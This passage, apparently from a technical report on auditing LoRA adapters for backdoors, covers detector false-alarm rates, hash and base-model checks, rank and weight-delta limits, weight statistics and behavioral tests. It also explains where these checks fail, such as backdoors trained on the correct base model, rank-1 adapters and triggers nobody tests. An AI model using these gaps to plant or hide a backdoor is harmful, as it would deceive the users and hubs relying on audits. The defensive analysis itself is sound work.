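| Clean adapters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

For half the flags to be right, the detector can wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 clean adapters. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is this low, researchers would have to test it on about 30,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. The file detectors described earlier were each tested on between 4 and 50 clean files.

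A flag is still useful to someone choosing an adapter. It raises the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which may be reason enough to pick a different file. A hub that wants to remove backdoored files has to investigate further. Suppose it runs a second detector that also catches every backdoor and wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, about 10 false alarms remain with the 10 real backdoors. More false alarms would remain if the detectors looked for similar signs, because they would share more of their mistakes.

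The hub could also audit its most popular adapters first. If downloads follow the pattern in Kliukovkin's sample, a thorough audit of the top 1,000 would cover 30% of downloads.

An adapter that passes is probably clean, but mainly because we assumed backdoors are rare. If the detector caught 88% of backdoors, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner did, it would miss about one of the 10 backdoored adapters, or roughly 1 in 80,000 of the unflagged adapters. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor only about eightfold from the assumed 1 in 10,000.

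### Checking the file and its origin

An auditor judging a single adapter can start with the easiest checks, beginning with whether the file's format allows it to run code. The auditor can then record the file's hash. If someone later takes over the repository and replaces the file, the new file will have a different hash. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, published partial hashes of the six Llama adapters they examined so that others could confirm they had the same files. Some adapters also come with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the auditor can compare it with the base model's.

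These checks miss any hidden behavior that the producer added before publishing the file, since a malicious producer can also sign it.

### Checking the base model

Aharon and colleagues compared the base model named in each adapter's configuration with the one they planned to use. They also required the total size of the weight delta to be above 1.0, where the size is

‖Δ‖ = √(Σ_l ‖(a/r)B_l A_l‖²)

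The sum covers all the adapted matrices, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

They applied both checks to 80 adapters found by searching Hugging Face for two base models, and only 6 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had too small a delta. Most of the 41 may be labeled correctly. The searches for Mistral 7B, for example, mostly returned adapters for older versions of that model, and those adapters may work well with the versions they were made for.

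Using an adapter with the wrong base model can severely reduce accuracy. One adapter's hub page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a merge of four compatible adapters, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Yet in a test on ten short prompts, the adapter's effect looked much like that of a compatible one. A quick trial can therefore miss severe damage, even when nobody tried to hide it.

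A backdoor trained on the correct base model passes this check, as Aharon and colleagues acknowledge. The check also relies on a name the producer supplied, and it can't reveal a hidden behavior that was already in the base model.

### Checking the adapted layers and the rank

The auditor can use the rank and the list of adapted matrices to estimate how much the adapter could store. Working these out from the weights is safer than trusting a single figure in the configuration, because some adapters use different ranks for different matrices or also train individual vocabulary entries. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* excluded both kinds of adapter from its collection. Trained vocabulary entries deserve a closer look because changing one affects only text that contains that token.

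These details show where a backdoor could be, but not whether there is one. An adapter that doesn't modify the MLPs can still contain a working backdoor.

A hub could limit the rank of the adapters it accepts, which would reduce their capacity. Going from rank 16 to rank 1 cuts the earlier estimate from 40 million parameters to 2.5 million, and from about two million one-token backdoors to about 135,000. But one backdoor is reason enough to worry, and Clarke and colleagues' rank-1 adapters held a reliable one. The backdoors in Lelle's rank-8 adapters were less reliable, but a filter is still badly compromised if it lets through half of all triggered attacks.

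Rank doesn't limit how strongly an adapter changes the model, either. Among the four Llama adapters that Aharon and colleagues used for merging, the one with the lowest rank, 8, had by far the largest delta, at 16.6. The other three had rank 32 and deltas between 1.1 and 1.7. The size of the delta is a more direct limit on what an adapter can do, because for an input x

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖

One adapter that failed the check had a delta of only 0.02 and behaved almost exactly like the base model, so it probably had no working backdoor, but it had no useful effect either. The smallest delta among the four merged adapters was 1.07, which was large enough to lower accuracy on the math problems by five points.

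A strict rank limit would also exclude most existing adapters. In Kliukovkin's sample, 81% have rank 16, 32 or 64, so a limit of 8 would exclude all of those. Users could still exceed the limit by merging two adapters that each comply.

### Comparing weight statistics

The next step is to compare the adapter's weights with those of clean adapters for the same base model and rank. Lelle considers the need for a separate threshold at each rank a practical problem rather than a fundamental one, because an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration.

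Finding suitable clean adapters is harder. On Lelle's best statistic, clean and backdoored adapters came within about 1% of each other even with the same task and training setup, and public adapters vary much more. The deltas of the four adapters in Aharon and colleagues' merge differed in total size by a factor of 15. This is a different statistic from Lelle's, but it suggests that ordinary differences in training could easily hide the effect of a backdoor. An auditor also can't be certain that adapters downloaded as a reference are clean. Training several clean adapters for the same task avoids both problems, but the user could then use one of those instead.

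Weight statistics can miss a backdoor of an unfamiliar kind, one in a matrix the statistics don't cover, or one designed to keep the weights looking normal. The tests described earlier used adapters with triggers, so they don't show whether weight statistics can reveal a broad disposition.

### Testing behavior

Behavioral tests compare the model's answers with and without the adapter. They should cover the advertised task, harmful requests, topics where someone might want to influence users, and likely triggers.

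Ordinary prompts are a good way to look for broad dispositions. If a disposition affects 1% of answers, 300 random prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one affected answer, though the auditor still has to recognize it. Running more ordinary prompts barely improves the chance of finding a secret trigger, and even a list of suspicious phrases can miss one, as Lelle's did.

Adapters trained in good faith can also change a model in unexpected ways. In Aharon and colleagues' study, an adapter trained on math problems lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 70.7% to 66.0%, while its score on harder problems rose by one point. An unexplained change is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that someone planted a behavior.

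### Testing the final model

The final tests should use the model as people will run it, because merging affects both backdoors and ordinary abilities. When Aharon and colleagues merged their four adapters, the score on a coding test fell from 62.8% to 44.5% at full strength and to 56.1% at half strength, although every adapter had passed both checks. Such damage makes it harder to tell whether a strange answer comes from a hidden behavior or a poor merge.

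An auditor sometimes has no single final model to test. At least one of the systems in Kliukovkin's study combines several adapters separately for each request. Twenty adapters, the median number in these systems' main experiments, can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, each a different model. The software that runs the adapters can also matter, because 25 of the 62 systems only approximate the adapter's normal output, for example by compressing the adapter or switching it off partway through an answer.

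Even tests of the exact combination that people will use can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.
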